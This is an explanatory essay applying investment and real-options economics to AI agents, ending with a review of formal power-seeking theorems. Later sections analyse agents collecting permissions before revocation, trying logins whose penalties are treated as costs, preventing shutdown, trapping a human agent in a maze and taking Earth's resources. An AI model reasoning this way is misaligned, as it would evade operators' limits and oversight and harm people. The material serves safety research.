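In these examples the hundredth worker adds as much as the first. Real workers often compete for the same files, and a sensible agent gives the most productive jobs to the first few, so later workers tend to add less. Insect colonies have a similar problem. *How competition between overlapping generations can influence optimal egg-laying strategies* (Johansson, Arce and Gill, 2023) assumes that a bumblebee colony's food income rises ever more slowly as it adds foragers, partly because they compete for nearby flowers and must fly further.

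Let k workers together produce √k points per step, so that 25 workers produce 5 points and 100 workers produce 10. Adding one worker then raises output by about 1/(2√k), which economists call the marginal yield. The worker is worth adding only if this covers the discount rate plus the failure rate, or depreciation in the language of accounting. Calling that sum q and setting 1/(2√k) equal to it gives

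k = 1/(4q²).

With a required rate of 0.05, the agent stops at 100 workers. With a required rate of 0.10, it stops at 25.

Lengthening the episode now has much more effect on how long the agent keeps its workers than on how many it has. Suppose the required rate of 0.05 consists of 4% failures and 1% discounting. Starting from one worker, the agent reinvests everything for about 24 steps, until it has 100. It then spends 4 of its 10 points of output per step on replacing failed workers and harvests the other 6. About 30 steps before the end, it stops replacing them because a new worker would no longer earn back its cost. The agent peaks at 100 workers whether the episode lasts 200 steps or 400.

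If returns were constant, with each worker always producing 0.1 points per step, 100 workers would still produce 10 points per step. But with the same failures and discounting, the agent would reach about 71,000 workers in a 200-step episode and more than 11 billion in a 400-step one.

An agent that doesn't discount the future still stops at 156 workers, even if the episode never ends, because its required rate is still the 4% failure rate. Any further worker would add less output than it takes to keep replacing it. At 625 workers, replacements would use up everything the workers produced.

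### Nations that save and organisms that grow

Economists reached the same stopping condition when they studied national saving. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should put aside. If people discount future enjoyment at a constant rate, he found, saving stops once the marginal yield of capital has fallen to that rate. In the later version of his model that Tannira and Bettencourt use, capital also wears out, and consumption grows at the rate

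(marginal yield − depreciation − discount rate)/η,

where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When the numerator reaches zero, consumption and capital both stop growing. A large η slows the approach but leaves the final stock unchanged.

Ramsey thought it indefensible to discount the enjoyment of later generations, so his main case has no discounting and no final date. He concluded that even then a nation would reach or approach a maximum rate of enjoyment, which he called bliss, either because more capital no longer increased income or leisure, or because people had no use for more of either. Getting there takes heavy saving. In his illustration, where bliss requires an income of £5,000 a year, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300 of it. A person with a long but finite life would follow a plan like the file agent's, saving first and "subsequently splashing".

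Saving goes on without end if returns never diminish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) models an economy where every unit of capital yields 5% a year and more consumption is always better. Capital and consumption then grow forever, provided the discount rate is below 5%. With logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 3% implies saving 40% of output every year, and a rate of 0.1% implies saving 98%, however rich or poor the economy is. The entry calls the 98% figure outlandish and treats it as a warning against choosing a discount rate near zero without first checking what it implies.

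Growing organisms face the same choice as the worker programs, since energy they spend on growth increases the energy they can later spend on offspring. Tannira and Bettencourt show that if the number of offspring is proportional to the energy spent on them, an organism should put all its energy into growth until it reaches a certain size, then all of it into reproduction. At that size, the marginal energy yield of body mass equals the death rate plus the population's growth rate. Population growth matters because it makes later offspring a smaller share of the total. In a standard model of body growth, doubling the sum of the death rate, the population's growth rate and the body's maintenance rate reduces the best adult mass to a sixteenth.

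The UCCS handout reports that social insect colonies closely follow the workers-first plan and switch at nearly the best time, but it cites no particular experiment. The evidence on plants is more detailed but fits the models less well. *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* (Wenk and Falster, 2015) reviewed 34 studies of how perennial plants divide their spare energy. Some species switched abruptly from growth to reproduction, but most shifted gradually. Models with constant returns always predict an abrupt switch, and biologists named this mismatch Cole's paradox.

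Wenk and Falster consider the paradox largely resolved, because returns in nature often aren't constant. For example, photosynthesis becomes less efficient as some plants grow, and in one cactus species, insects destroy a larger share of the flowers when the plant invests more in flowering. They also list unpredictable environments as a cause of gradual schedules, but *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* reports that environmental fluctuations alone aren't enough in insect colonies. An agent's acquisitions could be gradual for the same reasons, so an observer shouldn't take the lack of a sharp switch as evidence that the agent isn't investing sensibly.

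### What unlimited acquisition would require

A long horizon gives purchases time to pay for themselves, but an agent will keep acquiring assets without limit only if the yield also stays above the required rate as its stock grows. That takes constant returns, a goal that more output always advances, and no rivals who drive up prices or take what the agent has built.

Constant returns are more plausible for rented computers than for logins. The thousandth computer can run the same program as the first, so an agent with plenty of separate tasks might see little decline in returns until it runs out of tasks or buys so much computing that it pushes up the price. A second login to the same system usually adds nothing.

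A pass mark also limits acquisition, since an agent that needs 150 files has no use for more workers than it takes to reach that number reliably and on time. Ramsey assumed a similar limit, a maximum useful income, when he considered families that discount the future at different rates. The patient families save until they reach that maximum, and the impatient ones sink to bare subsistence. Without the maximum, the most patient families would keep accumulating until the return on capital fell to their discount rate.

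Rivals can make it worthwhile for an agent to acquire either less or more. Ramsey assumed that nobody else would consume a nation's savings and that no disaster would destroy them, and Tannira and Bettencourt consider only a single agent. If others might take what an agent has built, the chance of losing it acts like depreciation. In the square-root example, an extra 5% chance per step of losing each worker to a rival raises the required rate from 0.05 to 0.10 and reduces the best stock from 100 to 25. But where success depends on having more than others, competition can make a larger stock worthwhile. Wenk and Falster note that a plant that keeps growing can outcompete its neighbours for light, which improves its chances of survival.

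Even when returns diminish, the stopping point can be very high. If k workers produce √k output and the required rate is 0.1% per step, the agent stops at 250,000 workers. A very patient agent with durable assets could therefore acquire a great deal before it had reason to stop. Whether that would be enough to endanger people is a separate question.

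## Uncertain gains: buying now, waiting, or paying for information

An agent often doesn't know how useful an acquisition will be until it has seen more of its task. The standard NPV calculation averages the possible gains, weighted by their probabilities, and subtracts the cost. This figure is the right guide if the agent must buy now or never. If it can also buy later, it may do better to wait, even when the average gain exceeds the cost.

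Suppose an asset costs 20 points and is equally likely to yield 2 points per step or 0.5. It might be a paid tool that reads only some file formats, in a task where the agent hasn't yet seen most of the files. After five steps the agent will know the yield, whether or not it has bought the tool. The agent doesn't discount future points, and the 20 points are an irreversible cost, meaning it can't recover them if the yield is low.

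If the agent buys with T steps left, it gains 1.25 points per step on average, so the NPV is 1.25T − 20. If it waits, it learns the yield with T − 5 steps left and, unless the run is long, buys only the good asset. Waiting is therefore worth half of (2(T − 5) − 20), or T − 15. The table compares the two and adds what the agent would expect to earn if it could learn the yield at once.

| Steps left | Buy now | Wait five steps | Learn the yield at once | Most it should pay to learn at once |
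|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 17.5 | 15 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 |

With 16 steps left, buying now only breaks even, while waiting is worth 1 point. With 18 steps, buying now has an NPV of 2.5, but waiting is worth 3, so the agent should wait even though buying now has a positive NPV. The two options tie at 20 steps. With 40 steps, buying now is better by 5 points, because even the bad asset then earns back its 20 points and waiting would not prevent a loss.

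### Why the bad outcome decides

The option value of waiting is what an agent gains by postponing an irreversible investment until it knows more. The name comes from finance, where an option is a right to buy something later at a fixed price. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50 permanently, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net present value of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net present value of $386. If the firm builds now, it gives up that $386, so the factory's full cost is $1,186, more than the $1,100 its expected sales are worth today. The firm should build now only if the factory costs less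 than $642 or, at $800, if the chance of a price rise is above 88%.

An agent should wait in these cases even if it doesn't mind risk and cares only about its average score, because waiting raises that average.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) concluded that an investor should commit if the loss from waiting exceeds the chance that the next news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. In the tool example, waiting five steps loses 6.25 points of output on average. With 16 steps left, an agent that had bought the bad asset would discover after five steps that the remaining 11 will return only 5.5 of the 20 points it spent. That 14.5-point mistake has a probability of one half, so it averages 7.25 points, and waiting is better by 1. With 20 steps left, the average mistake is 6.25 points and the two choices are equally good. With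 40, it is only 1.25, so buying now is better.

Good news has no place in the comparison except through what the agent misses while it waits. If the good asset's yield rose from 2 points to 3 after the fifth step, buying now and waiting would gain equally, and the choice between them would stay the same. The bad outcome is different. Call its probability p, and let g and b be the yields of the good and bad assets, c the price and d the delay. Buying now is then better than waiting to buy only the good asset if

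(1 − p)gd + pbT > pc.

The first term is the good asset's output that the agent would miss by waiting, the second is what the bad asset would earn over the whole run, and the right side is the money at risk. The number of steps left, T, appears only alongside b, so if the bad asset yields nothing, a longer run gives the agent no more reason to buy now. With b at zero in the tool example, waiting beats buying now by 5 points whether 20 steps remain or 2,000. A long horizon therefore favours early buying only for assets likely to be of at least some use.

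### How large a margin to demand

In these examples, a single piece of news resolves all the uncertainty. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) develops a general theory of investment for firms that can wait for better information but will never have complete information. It builds partly on McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), which analyzes a project whose value fluctuates randomly. The paper opens with the example of a canal through the Everglades. The government could postpone the canal and still build it next year, but it couldn't undo the damage to the wetland after building it, so McDonald and Siegel argued that benefits should exceed costs by some margin before construction starts.

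McDonald and Siegel derived that margin for an opportunity that never expires. The investor should wait until the project's value reaches ε/(ε − 1) times its cost, where ε is the number greater than 1 that solves

½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ.

Here α is the expected growth rate of the project's value, σ² is the variance of its yearly rate of change and ρ is the discount rate. If α is zero and σ² equals ρ, the equation reduces to ε(ε − 1) = 2, so ε is 2 and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. With a discount rate of 2%, this requires a yearly standard deviation of only about 14%. An opportunity to invest a dollar in a project worth a dollar, with an NPV of zero, is then worth 25 cents. The 1986 journal version found that a factor of two could also be right for risk-averse investors who spread their money widely.

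An agent in an episode of fixed length should usually set a buying threshold lower than twice the asset's cost. As McDonald and Siegel note, at the last date an investor can act, any project worth more than its cost is worth taking. Unlike their investor, the agent also has less time to use the asset with every step it waits. Still, the factor of two shows how far the break-even rule can be from the best policy when an asset's usefulness keeps changing.

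### Slow payback when the discount rate may change

The discount rate can be uncertain too. *Payback Without Apology* (Boyle and Guthrie, 2005) compares projects with the same NPV but different payback periods, for a firm that can invest now or wait to see whether interest rates rise or fall. It proves that the slower project needs a higher NPV to justify investing now. A change in the interest rate has a larger effect on gains that arrive far in the future, so a slow project's value increases more if rates fall. If rates rise instead, a firm that waited doesn't invest.

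Suppose two purchases each cost 100 points. One yields 24.95 points per step for 5 steps and pays back in about 4. The other yields 7.66 points per step for 25 steps and pays back in about 13. At a discount rate of 5% per step, both have an NPV of 8. At the next step, the rate will change permanently to either 3% or 7%, with equal chance. Waiting one step makes the fast purchase worth 7.9, so the agent should buy it now. Waiting makes the slow purchase worth 15.9, because its NPV would be 33.4 at the lower rate and the agent would skip it at the higher one, so the agent should wait to decide on it.

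An agent whose discount rate includes its chance of being interrupted may also have reason to wait until it learns how likely interruption is. If the operator will soon decide whether to keep the project running, the agent has more reason to postpone a purchase that takes 13 steps to pay back than one that takes 4.

In Boyle and Guthrie's model, a fast payback lowers the NPV that a project needs, but this matters only where waiting has substantial value. They therefore don't recommend choosing the shortest payback regardless of NPV, and they see support for this in surveys showing that most firms use payback alongside discounting methods. Crude rules such as fixed hurdle rates and payback limits can also come close to the best timing. According to Dobbs, in *How Bad Can Short Termism Be?*, these rules often lose little value when a project's income is growing or volatile.

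### Rivals, refunds and purchases in stages

Waiting is worth less if someone else may take the opportunity first. With 18 steps left in the tool example, waiting is worth 3 points and buying now is worth 2.5. The agent should buy now if the chance that a rival takes the only copy during the five-step wait is more than one in six, or about 3.6% per step.

A constant chance that the opportunity becomes worthless adds to the discount rate, just as a constant chance of interruption does. In McDonald and Siegel's case with a 2% discount rate and a required ratio of two, a 4% yearly chance of losing the opportunity lowers the ratio to 1.5, and a 10% chance lowers it to 1.33. If the arrival of competitors instead makes the project's expected value fall by 5% a year, the required ratio is about 1.2.

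A rival can eliminate the value of waiting, but this doesn't make the purchase more worthwhile. As Pindyck points out, the ordinary NPV rule applies to a firm that can't wait. With 12 steps left, buying the tool loses 5 points on average, so the agent should let the rival have it unless the rival's ownership would harm the agent further.

An agent has a reason to hurry if a rival may take an asset first, but a reason to buy less if the rival may take it after the agent has acquired it, as with the workers in the previous section.

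Refunds also encourage early buying. According to *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (1996), a firm's ability to sell capacity later generally raises its incentive to invest, while the ability to expand later lowers it. Suppose the agent in the tool example has 16 steps left and can return the asset after five. A refund of more than 7.5 of the 20 points then makes buying now better than waiting. With a full refund, the agent is in effect renting. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, conclude that a fully reversible project is worth starting once its current income covers the opportunity cost of the money tied up in it.

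Paying in stages has a similar effect. *Real Options*, a primer on such decisions, notes that an investor who does this can abandon the project midway if the news is bad. Suppose the agent with 16 steps left can pay 5 points to use the tool for the first five steps, and the other 15 only if it wants to continue. It expects to earn 6.25 points in the trial period. If the tool is good, it pays the 15 and earns 22 more. Otherwise, it stops. This plan is worth 4.75 points, compared with 1 for waiting and 0 for buying outright.

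### Paying to find out

The last column of the opening table gives the most the agent should pay to learn the asset's yield immediately. This amount rises to 5 points, then falls to zero at 40 steps, where the agent would buy either asset and knowing the yield couldn't change its decision. If the bad asset yielded nothing, the information would still be worth 5 points at 40 steps or at 400.

Waiting for information makes sense only if it will arrive without the agent acting. Bernanke notes that uncertainty that won't shrink soon gives an investor no reason to delay. Often the only way to find out what a tool can do is to use it, and in that case uncertainty is a reason to act.

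Tannira and Bettencourt analyse this as an investment in information. Their example is a simple multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. The safe option gives F points per step, where F is between 0 and 1. The risky option has a chance ψ, smaller than F, of being good, in which case it always gives 1 point per step. Otherwise it always gives nothing. A single trial reveals whether the risky option is good.

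The trial costs F − ψ in expected reward. With probability ψ the agent gains 1 − F at every later step, so the expected dividend is ψ(1 − F) per step. In an endless episode, the dividend divided by the cost must exceed the hurdle rate, (1 − γ)/γ, as in the earlier break-even calculation. That gives a threshold for the safe payoff:

F < ψ/(1 − γ + γψ).

The right side is the risky option's Gittins index, the safe payoff at which the agent would be indifferent between the two.

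| Discount factor | Threshold if the chance of success is 20% | Threshold if the chance of success is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

An agent with a discount factor of zero considers only immediate rewards, so it tries an option with a 20% chance of success only if the safe option yields less than 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, it tries the same option even if the safe one yields 0.95 per step. It would also give up a reward of 0.6 for one step to try an option with a 2% chance of success, because a success keeps yielding rewards for the rest of the episode.

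The episode's length imposes a similar limit even without discounting. If the safe option yields 0.5 points and the chance of success is 20%, a trial loses 0.3 points on average and gains back 0.1 per later step, so it needs more than 3 later steps to come out ahead. If the safe option yields 0.9, it needs more than 35. Exploration is therefore best done early in a run, though a trained policy may never learn to explore even when doing so would increase total reward.

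The formula favors exploration by assuming that one trial settles the question, when noisy results would require several, and that a failed trial does no harm beyond the lost payoff.

Agents can also learn about an option without using it, for example by reading one tool's documentation while working with another. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) models an agent that chooses which of two projects to use and, separately, how to divide its attention between them. An agent that learns only through use may settle permanently on the worse project, but one that can spend any attention at all on the project it isn't using eventually settles on the better one. An agent free to direct all its attention should study the project most likely to change its choice, even if that is the less promising one. A very impatient agent has little use for information,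 and the paper finds that the freedom to learn separately is most valuable at intermediate levels of patience and initial confidence.

### Access that may be unnecessary or temporary

Suppose an agent can request access to a database at a cost of 20 points. If its task turns out to need the database, access adds 2 points per step, and otherwise it adds nothing. The agent will recognise the need when it arises, but approval then takes m steps. By waiting, it risks losing 2m points of output. By requesting access in advance, it risks wasting 20 points. If q is the chance that it will need the database, and enough steps will remain to make needed access worthwhile, it should ask in advance only if

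2mq > 20(1 − q).

If approval takes 5 steps, the agent should ask in advance only when the chance of needing access is above two thirds. If approval takes 20 steps, the threshold falls to one third, and if it is instant, the agent should never ask in advance. The length of the task doesn't affect these thresholds, so even a very patient agent should wait until it needs access if its operator responds quickly, but slow approval gives the same agent a reason to collect permissions it may never use.

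The possibility of revocation can favor either waiting or buying now. Suppose the agent already needs the database, and a security review in five steps may cancel every login. Buying now brings in 10 points before the review but puts the 20-point cost at risk. If enough steps remain, the agent should buy now if the chance of cancellation is below one half and wait for the result if it is higher. Now suppose the review may refuse new logins but will leave existing ones in place. The agent then has nothing to gain by waiting and should apply at once. A developer who protects existing access while tightening the rules for newcomers therefore gives agents a reason to apply early. If the chance of revocation is the same at every step, the agent learns nothing by waiting and has no reason to delay, but access must earn a higher return to be worth buying.

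If an agent can discover whether a login is useful only by trying it, penalties must outweigh the value of that information to deter it. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 points per step and finds another login with a 20% chance of raising this to 1. Trying the login uses up 0.3 points, and the expected dividend is 0.1 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, later dividends are worth 0.9 points, so any expected penalty above 0.6 deters the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth 9.9 points, and the expected penalty must exceed 9.6, sixteen times as much.

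A more patient agent has more future reward to lose if the run ends. The first agent should not try the login if doing so has more than about an 11% chance of ending the run; for the second agent, the threshold is about 16%.

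## What the formal arguments for power-seeking imply when acquisition has a cost

All the examples so far have specified the agent's goal. Safety researchers often have to predict the behaviour of agents whose goals they don't know, and several have proved theorems for that case. They usually conclude that such an agent will probably prefer whichever action leaves it more options. Most of the proofs either compare actions that cost the same or ignore costs.

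### A measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve goals in general. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a reward to each state. Their measure, POWER, is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

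POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V is the discounted total reward the agent would collect by acting optimally from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front is the hurdle rate r from the break-even calculation. It converts a discounted total into the steady reward per step that would be worth the same, so POWER is on the same scale as the rewards.

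Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the agent can reach only one resting place, where it then stays, its POWER is 1/2. With two to choose from, its POWER is the average reward of the better one, which is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4. In general, n resting places give a POWER of n/(n + 1). Each extra resting place adds less than the one before, and the fourth adds only 0.05.

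Delay reduces POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one state immediately offers two states where the agent can stay, and another offers three after a one-step wait. The second has more POWER only if the discount factor γ exceeds 2/3.

### What the theorems prove

The main result in the 2021 version of the paper is about "most" reward functions, meaning most of the versions you get by taking any one reward function and shuffling which state gets which reward. Suppose a left door leads to one resting place, a right door leads to two, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. Of the six ways to assign the rewards, four put the 3 on the right, so going right is the best action for most of the shuffled versions. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that the action that keeps more options open is optimal for at least as many shuffled versions as the other action.

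For discount factors below 1, this result requires the larger set of futures to contain a copy of the smaller one, so that once you relabel the states, every future behind the left door also exists behind the right one. A future includes its timing, because a visit to a state t steps from now has weight γ^t. If both doors take one step to open, the copy can be exact, and the result holds for every discount factor. If the right door takes ten steps longer, the timings no longer match, and the theorem doesn't apply.

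A separate theorem covers the case where γ equals 1, in which the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run. A delay of any fixed length doesn't change that average, so the timings needn't match. Optimal policies tend to reach states that offer more ways to spend the rest of time, and tend to avoid any particular dead end, such as shutdown.

The 2019 version shows how much the result depends on taking the limit as γ approaches 1. In an environment with eleven states where the agent can stay forever, one of which represents shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions once γ is close enough to 1. That fraction stays the same however complex the actions needed to prevent shutdown are. But if prevention takes 100 unrewarded steps and γ is 0.99, the fraction falls to one third.

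That lower figure depends on the counting argument's assumption that shutdown may give as much reward as any other state. If shutdown gives no reward, which is more realistic for most tasks, the agent gives up no reward by spending 100 steps to prevent it. Prevention is then worthwhile at any discount factor above zero, unless it uses up something besides time.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They call this an extrapolation, and their theorems don't establish it. A proof would have to show that having money or computing power makes more futures reachable than acquiring it rules out, and that acquiring it doesn't take too long. Diminishing returns may also stop the agent well before it has taken everything.

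### Putting a price on extra options

A simple choice shows how close to 1 the discount factor has to be. An agent can go to a single state that pays a random reward between 0 and 1 at every step from the next one on. Or it can first spend d extra steps earning nothing and then settle in the best of three such states. The single state pays 1/2 on average and the best of three pays 3/4, so in expectation the larger set is better only if

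γ^d × 3/4 > 1/2, or γ^d > 2/3.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent should accept a delay of at most 40 steps. This limit comes from the earlier rule for setup time in an endless episode, applied to a setup that raises output by 50%. In an episode of fixed length without discounting, the larger set is better only if the episode is more than three times as long as the delay.

The same threshold determines which choice is optimal for most reward functions. The single state's reward is below any number y between 0 and 1 with probability y, so it is below the discounted reward of the best of three with an average probability of γ^d × 3/4. The table gives this probability as the share of reward functions for which the agent should choose the larger set.

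| Extra steps (d) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 68% | 74% | 75% |
| 40 | 1% | 50% | 72% | 75% |
| 100 | 0% | 27% | 68% | 75% |
| 400 | 0% | 1% | 50% | 75% |

The theorem for γ = 1 covers the case in the last column. For any given delay, most reward functions favour the larger set if the discount factor is high enough, even if it is below 1, but a delay of 1,000 steps requires a factor above 0.9996.

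Adding more options doesn't justify a much longer wait. Even with an unlimited number of states to choose from, the best reward is at most 1, twice the single state's average reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent should therefore wait at most 68 steps.

An agent also has to find its options. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an astronomical number of possible actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right there are three end states: one action leads to the first, one to the second, and all the rest to the third. POWER is higher on the right because an optimal agent could reach all three. But an agent that learned by trying actions at random would almost never discover the two rare ones, so it would have more choice on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a version of POWER based on the best policy the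 agent knows. To raise it, an agent may need to spend time exploring, which the original measure leaves out.

### Agents that already know what they want

The option value of waiting, discussed in the previous section, comes from the agent's own uncertainty. In the power-seeking theorems, the observer is uncertain about the agent's goal, but the agent knows it. An agent that knows which of three resting places it prefers has no reason to spend resources on access to the other two.

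Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform rewards and γ approaching 1. Moving north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and moving northeast leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet northeast is the best move for two thirds of reward functions. They call seeking POWER in such a case a detour.

POWER describes what an agent should aim for if it doesn't yet know its task. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that receives random tasks and has as much free time as it needs between them. It should spend that time moving to the state with the highest POWER. If it had to pay for the time, for example by the hour for computing, it would have to weigh that cost against the expected gain on the next task.

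### Planning horizon and position in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) computes POWER for a lone agent in a maze with 31 open cells and random rewards. With a discount factor of 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, where the agent can reach many cells in one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is highest near the centre of the maze, because rewards many steps away count almost fully.

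The researchers then added a second agent. Agent H, representing a human, learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while alone in the maze. Agent A, representing a powerful AI, then learns the best responses to those fixed policies. The two agents' goals are independent, so neither gains directly from the other's failure, but positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. The correlation between the two agents' POWER across all pairs of positions is −0.54 with a discount factor of 0.1 and −0.32 with a discount factor of 0.99.

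A rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell weakens the negative correlation for short horizons and strengthens it for long ones. With a discount factor of 0.1, both agents lose options by standing next to each other, so they share an interest in keeping apart, and the correlation weakens to −0.45. With a discount factor of 0.99, it strengthens from −0.32 to −0.45. Agent A's POWER is now highest where it can trap Agent H in a dead-end corridor, presumably because a trapped agent can't get in its way.

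Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that the advantage of these blocking positions appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above a discount factor of 0.9, though they didn't publish the data for the values in between. That would fit an investment whose benefits are spread over many steps, because a discount factor of 0.9 gives the later benefits little weight. But the maze is tiny and Agent H never learns to avoid the trap, so the experiment is weak evidence of where such a threshold would lie in other environments.

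An agent also can't tell from a map of POWER whether to travel to the best position. Turner and colleagues prove that if a lone agent can move between two neighbouring states in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ)/γ, which is also the hurdle rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is about 0.01 when rewards range from 0 to 1. A patient agent can walk to the centre of the maze whenever it needs to, so it gains little by being there in advance. Position matters much more to a patient agent when it can't undo a move, or when another agent can close the route.

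### Resources that take resources to obtain

The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares is closer to ordinary investment, because actions in it can use up resources as well as produce them. The agent spends resources in separate regions of a universe and cares only about the universe's final state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask when the agent would take resources from a region whose condition doesn't matter to it.

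Their theorems concern cheap lunches, which return the resources they use, and free lunches, which need none to begin with. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, taking it can't make the agent worse off. If the proceeds also let the agent achieve a better result than it otherwise could, every optimal plan takes resources from the region, which the agent doesn't care about. Another theorem covers an agent that cares about the region, but only up to a certain amount. This agent will still interfere with the region if it gains more than that amount elsewhere, so the amount acts as the price of the region's resources.

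The requirement that the resources be idle accounts for opportunity cost. Energy that an agent needs for its main work this week isn't available for building solar panels, even if the panels would return it next month. The formal definition of a cheap lunch is stricter than the solar-panel example suggests, because every action has to return at least what it used by the next step. Panels that take ten steps to return the energy used to build them don't qualify, so the theorems don't cover any investment with a payback period longer than one step.

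The paper's example, the Bit Universe, shows the basic result when acquiring resources requires no investment. Each region contains a number of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it, to gain a unit of energy, and can use a unit of energy to switch a bit from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If enough 0s remain elsewhere, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about.

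If entering a region takes 30 units of energy, the agent should enter a region with 100 bits, for a net gain of 70 units, but not one with 20 bits. The agent in the paper can burn all 100 bits because it chooses when to stop. With a deadline of 25 steps, even the 100-bit region would be a loss, because the agent can burn only one bit per step in each region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent with no interest in people would leave them alone only if Earth's resources weren't worth the cost of taking them. They find it implausible that the resources wouldn't be worth taking. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. They add that the agent wouldn't spare Earth just because it could find more energy in space. This is correct by the NPV rule, since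 a better project elsewhere is a reason to reject a profitable one only if the two compete for the same limited resources.

Their figures cover only the yield and leave out costs such as building the equipment and overcoming any resistance. In their model, the agent trades with humans as long as trade brings in more than force would. Human defences can therefore protect people by raising the cost of force, but they protect less as the agent becomes more capable.

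### Free and costly information

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption that rewards arrive step by step. The agent follows a decision tree that ends in one of several outcomes, and it maximises expected utility, the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. A position gives the agent more power if the agent can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over the outcomes from there. Tarsney assumes almost nothing about the agent's goals except that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes and that no outcome is favoured in advance.

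Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything the alternative does and something more. If the better position extends the range of possibilities in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The result is weaker when the two positions offer different outcomes. If relabelling the outcomes would make one position offer everything the other does and something more, the agent is at least as likely to choose that position as the other, but not always more likely.

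Free information fits the first of these results. Suppose an agent may open only one of two files, and the fact it needs is equally likely to be in either. It succeeds half the time. If it can first read a free index, it can always choose the right file. It could also ignore the index and still succeed half the time, so reading it can't hurt. In general, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it, a result known as Good's theorem.

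Now suppose there is a 10% chance that reading the index will end the agent's session. If the agent reads the index and ignores it, its chance of success falls from 50% to 45%. Reading the index therefore no longer preserves every option the agent had before, so the theorem doesn't apply. The agent has to compare its chances of success with and without the index. Reading and using it raises the chance from 50% to 90%, so the risk is worth taking. If the agent had already been 95% sure which file to open, taking the same risk would have been a mistake, because it would have lowered the chance to 90%.

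In a passage Tarsney quotes, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that if power means being able to pursue your ends without incurring costs, it is trivial to say that power is useful. Tarsney replies that the results also imply a willingness to bear costs, because any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would accept some risk to reach a position that is better in every direction. That answers the objection, but the theorem guarantees only that a small enough risk is acceptable, and for some agents the largest acceptable risk could be one in a million.

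How much risk is acceptable depends on what the agent would get otherwise. Suppose it expects utility A if it does nothing, B if it succeeds in gaining power, and L if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below

(B − A)/(B − L).

Tarsney argues that the case for power-seeking is more predictive when an agent has a good chance at near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. B is then close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If failure is worth 0, an agent that expects 0.1 from doing nothing should accept up to about a 90% chance of failure, while one that expects 0.95 should accept only about 5%. So agents that can already achieve most of what they want have little reason to risk failure to gain more power.

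How much an agent gains from power also depends on the kind of goal it has, which is why Tarsney finds that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, with four possible outcomes, one position might let an agent rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with only one bad outcome, does better in the first position, where it is certain to avoid it. An agent that is hard to please, with only one good outcome, does better in the second, where its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

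The two kinds of agent would also accept very different delays. In the earlier choice between one state and the best of three, suppose each state gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. If each state has a 1% chance of giving the reward, the best of three has almost three times the expected reward of the single state, which justifies a delay of up to 108 steps. If each has a 99% chance, the larger set doesn't justify even a one-step delay.

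### Objections to the theorems

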